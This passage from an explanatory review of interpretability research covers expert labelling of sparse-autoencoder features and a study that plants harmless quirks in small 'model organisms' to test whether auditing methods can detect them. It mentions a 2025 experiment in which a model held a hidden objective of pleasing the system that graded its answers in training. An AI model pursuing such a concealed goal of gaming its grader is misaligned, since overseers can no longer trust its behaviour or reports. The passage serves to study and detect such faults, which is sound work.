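Better descriptions can fix the last two problems but not incoherent splitting or noisy activation, which are faults of the autoencoder.

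One pair of features illustrates incoherent splitting. The first responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state". The second responded only to "state". A description of either feature could be accurate and score well, so an expert noticed the problem only by comparing the two.

Three experts each worked for about two hours and assigned a final category to between 85 and 106 features by hand. A classifier then used their decisions to label the rest. On this basis, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained and 43% to 46% were noisy.

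These percentages are uncertain. Kim and colleagues compared the labels with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They measured agreement by macro-F1, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, weights each category equally, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
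| One expert and the classifier | 0.37–0.41 |
| Two experts and the classifier | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts and the classifier | 0.62 |

The experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29, and the classifier supplied more than 99% of the labels used to calculate the percentages. It may do better on other features, because the reference set contains many difficult ones. The reference set is also one researcher's judgement, not ground truth.

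The experts were most useful for finding noisy features. Automatic scoring identified only 10% of these and rated 58% as well explained, whereas the experts, with the classifier's help, identified 67% to 87%. Automatic scoring was better than the experts at recognising adequate descriptions. It would make sense to use automatic scoring to narrow the search and have people examine any feature that an important conclusion depends on.

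The order in which the experts read the texts and descriptions also mattered. Two experts formed their own idea of the pattern from the texts before reading the descriptions. The third read the descriptions first and later reversed three decisions, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the descriptions' influence. This supports having experts state their expectations before they see an explanation, even when the subject is ordinary language.

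### Quirks planted in language models

A description of a feature can be accurate without helping anyone find out what the model will do. To test whether a method helps with this, researchers train a language model to have a known quirk, creating what they call a model organism, and check whether the method reveals the quirk. Other researchers ran a similar test by planting hospital tags in X-rays.

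Sparse autoencoders have had some success here. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 experiment in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective, which was to please the system that graded its answers in training. Teams succeeded by looking at which features were active.

Szablewski and colleagues suspected that many planted quirks are unrealistically easy to find because developers add them at the end of training with a narrow set of examples. They trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in discussions of the military. Six of their training methods used example conversations, documents that mention the quirk, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated data. The seventh worked the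 quirk into the pairs of answers from the model's original training.

A quirk may be easier to detect in a model that shows it more often, so the team adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also trained another 96 models to imitate the answers of models that already had a quirk. They then tried several methods of finding the quirks, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

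| How the model acquired the quirk | Average success of activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, quirk worked into the original training data | 10.8% |
| Imitating a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a model trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

The same detection method could therefore look useful or nearly useless depending on how the quirk got into the model. No training method always made quirks easiest to find, and the ranking of training methods often changed with the quirk, the base model and the detection method. Adding unrelated data had no consistent effect. Activation oracles did clearly worse in two of eight comparisons, clearly better in two and about the same in four.

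Szablewski and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves traces of the unusual training text inside the model, and that a method may detect those traces instead of the quirk. A model trained to imitate only another model's ordinary answers would have fewer such traces. The best results generally required a copy of the model from before the quirk was added, which an auditor of a real model may not have.

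Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the team left them out of the main results. This doesn't contradict the success in 2025, since the new models had only about a billion parameters and different quirks. But one success with one planted objective is weak evidence that inspecting features would expose a fault nobody had planted. The team recommends testing every method on several models that acquired the same quirk in different ways. They expect quirks from the earliest stages of training to be even harder to find, but they haven't tested this.
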